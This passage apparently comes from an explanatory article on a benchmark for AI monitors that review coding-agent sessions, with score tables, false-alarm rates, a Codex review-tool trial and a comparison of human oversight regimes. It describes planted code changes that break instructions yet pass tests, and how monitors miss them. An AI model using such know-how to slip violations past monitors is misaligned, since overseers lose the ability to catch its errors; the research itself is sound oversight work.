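SpecGAP removes requirements from a project's instructions but leaves the code that implements them. The monitor has to find the choices that the shortened instructions no longer settle. SilentSwap keeps the instructions the same but makes five changes to the code that violate them without failing the existing tests. FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent did. The monitor sees only the record before the objection and has to identify the decision that prompted it.

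The researchers tested eight models with the original material and with an "evidence graph". A program builds the graph by grouping related evidence, such as a request, the agent's action and its response, and linking the groups while keeping references to the source. The program uses fixed rules, so no language model interprets the evidence before the monitor reads it. These are the average scores across the eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

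| Part | Measure | What a high score means | Without graph | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Semantic F1 | Finds missing requirements with few unfounded findings | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| SpecGAP | Question quality | Asks questions that would settle the requirements it found | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SpecGAP | Localization F1 | Cites the right code | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| SilentSwap | Localization score | Identifies the changed lines | 0.41 | 0.56 |
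| SilentSwap | Localization correctness | Gets all five locations right; three or four earn half credit | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SilentSwap | Change correctness | Explains all five changes; four earn half credit | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| FeedbackTrace | Verification point alignment | Names the decision behind the user's objection | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| FeedbackTrace | Evidence support score | Cites valid, direct and sufficient evidence | 0.49 | 0.54 |
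| FeedbackTrace | Evidence hit rate | Cites at least one reference item | 0.51 | 0.56 |

F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of findings that are right, with recall (*R*), the share of reference answers found:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A monitor that makes eight findings and correctly identifies three of five missing requirements has a precision of 0.375, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.46. The average SpecGAP result with the graph was slightly worse.

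The graph helped more with finding evidence than with explaining what it meant. On SilentSwap, the average localization score rose by 0.15, but change correctness rose by only 0.03. For three models given the original material, the average evidence hit rate fell from 0.67 on the shortest third of FeedbackTrace sessions to 0.42 on the longest third. The graph raised the hit rate by about 0.11 on the longest sessions, where a user would most want help.

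### What the monitor's misses mean for its user

Every example in the main test warrants a warning, so Sun and colleagues also measured false alarms. From each part, they gave three models 50 examples that warranted a warning and 50 that did not. On FeedbackTrace with the graph, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the examples that warranted a warning and 16% of those that did not. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%, so it missed few problems but warned about almost every example.

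If 10 of a user's next 100 sessions contain a decision worth checking and these rates hold, GLM-5.3 would correctly flag about five of them and raise about 14 false alarms. About 6% of the sessions it did not flag would still contain a decision worth checking, compared with 10% of all sessions, so the absence of a warning should reassure the user only slightly. Luna would catch about nine of the ten, but the user would have to review 85 sessions to find them.

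In most misses, the monitor had the evidence it needed. In FeedbackTrace, the relevant events were visible to the monitor in every failure the researchers analysed in detail. In the other two parts, misjudging visible evidence accounted for roughly 70% to 80% of the failures analysed. Some programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* likewise produced evidence of a defect without recognising it. Adding a second monitor may not help much if both misread the same evidence.

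The models ran with little or no extra reasoning, and none was among the strongest available by December 2026, so current systems may do better. However, the FeedbackTrace examples come from decisions that users eventually noticed. Decisions that nobody questioned could be harder to find, and those are the ones users most need a monitor to catch.

Sun and colleagues also added the graph to a review tool for OpenAI's Codex and tried it on five research tasks based on known problems. In one task, the agent working without the tool recommended a classifier that scored 90 out of 120, against 86 for the original. With the tool, the agent found that 8 of the 80 extra training examples came from altered copies of the test data, and it kept the original. The tool led the agent to raise the key issue in all five tasks, but each comparison used only one run with it and one without. The researchers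 did not test whether people supervise better with the tool. A user who stopped checking what it didn't flag could lose some or all of the benefit.

### Work before, during and after a mission

The proposals reduce some of the supervisor's work by moving it to another time, and sometimes to another person.

| Approach | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 14 | Learn the system's limits | Monitor and intervene | Interpret, override or reverse results |
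| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Judge whether and how to authorise force | Operate the weapon with care | No specific review duty among those described above |
| Remedies for worn-down overseers | Train people and arrange shifts | Pause, question and hand over | Audit approvals and practise unaided |
| STARS | Choose a network and set constraints | Watch for interventions and override if needed | Review the timeline |
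| Mixed naval delegation | Separate critical from routine actions | Approve critical actions | Override routine actions if still possible |
| Monitoring model | State what matters | Answer questions about unclear choices | Check flagged decisions and sample the rest |

Operators can usually work more calmly beforehand, and one decision can cover many later events. Deciding in advance suits dangers that people can name and measure, such as spacecraft coming closer than a minimum distance. It would have helped with vehicle B only if the operator had thought of the radar beforehand and either marked the area as forbidden or classed any route near it as critical.

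A monitor has a better chance of catching a goal the operator forgot to state. It could detect that the planner was giving up secrecy to save fuel when nobody had said which mattered more. SpecGAP tests a similar skill, though only in software, where the monitor can read both the instructions and the code. A naval version would need access to the planner's scoring as well as the vehicles' routes. It would also have to prompt the operator to choose before the turn because, unlike a change to a file, the enemy's sighting of vehicle B can't be undone.
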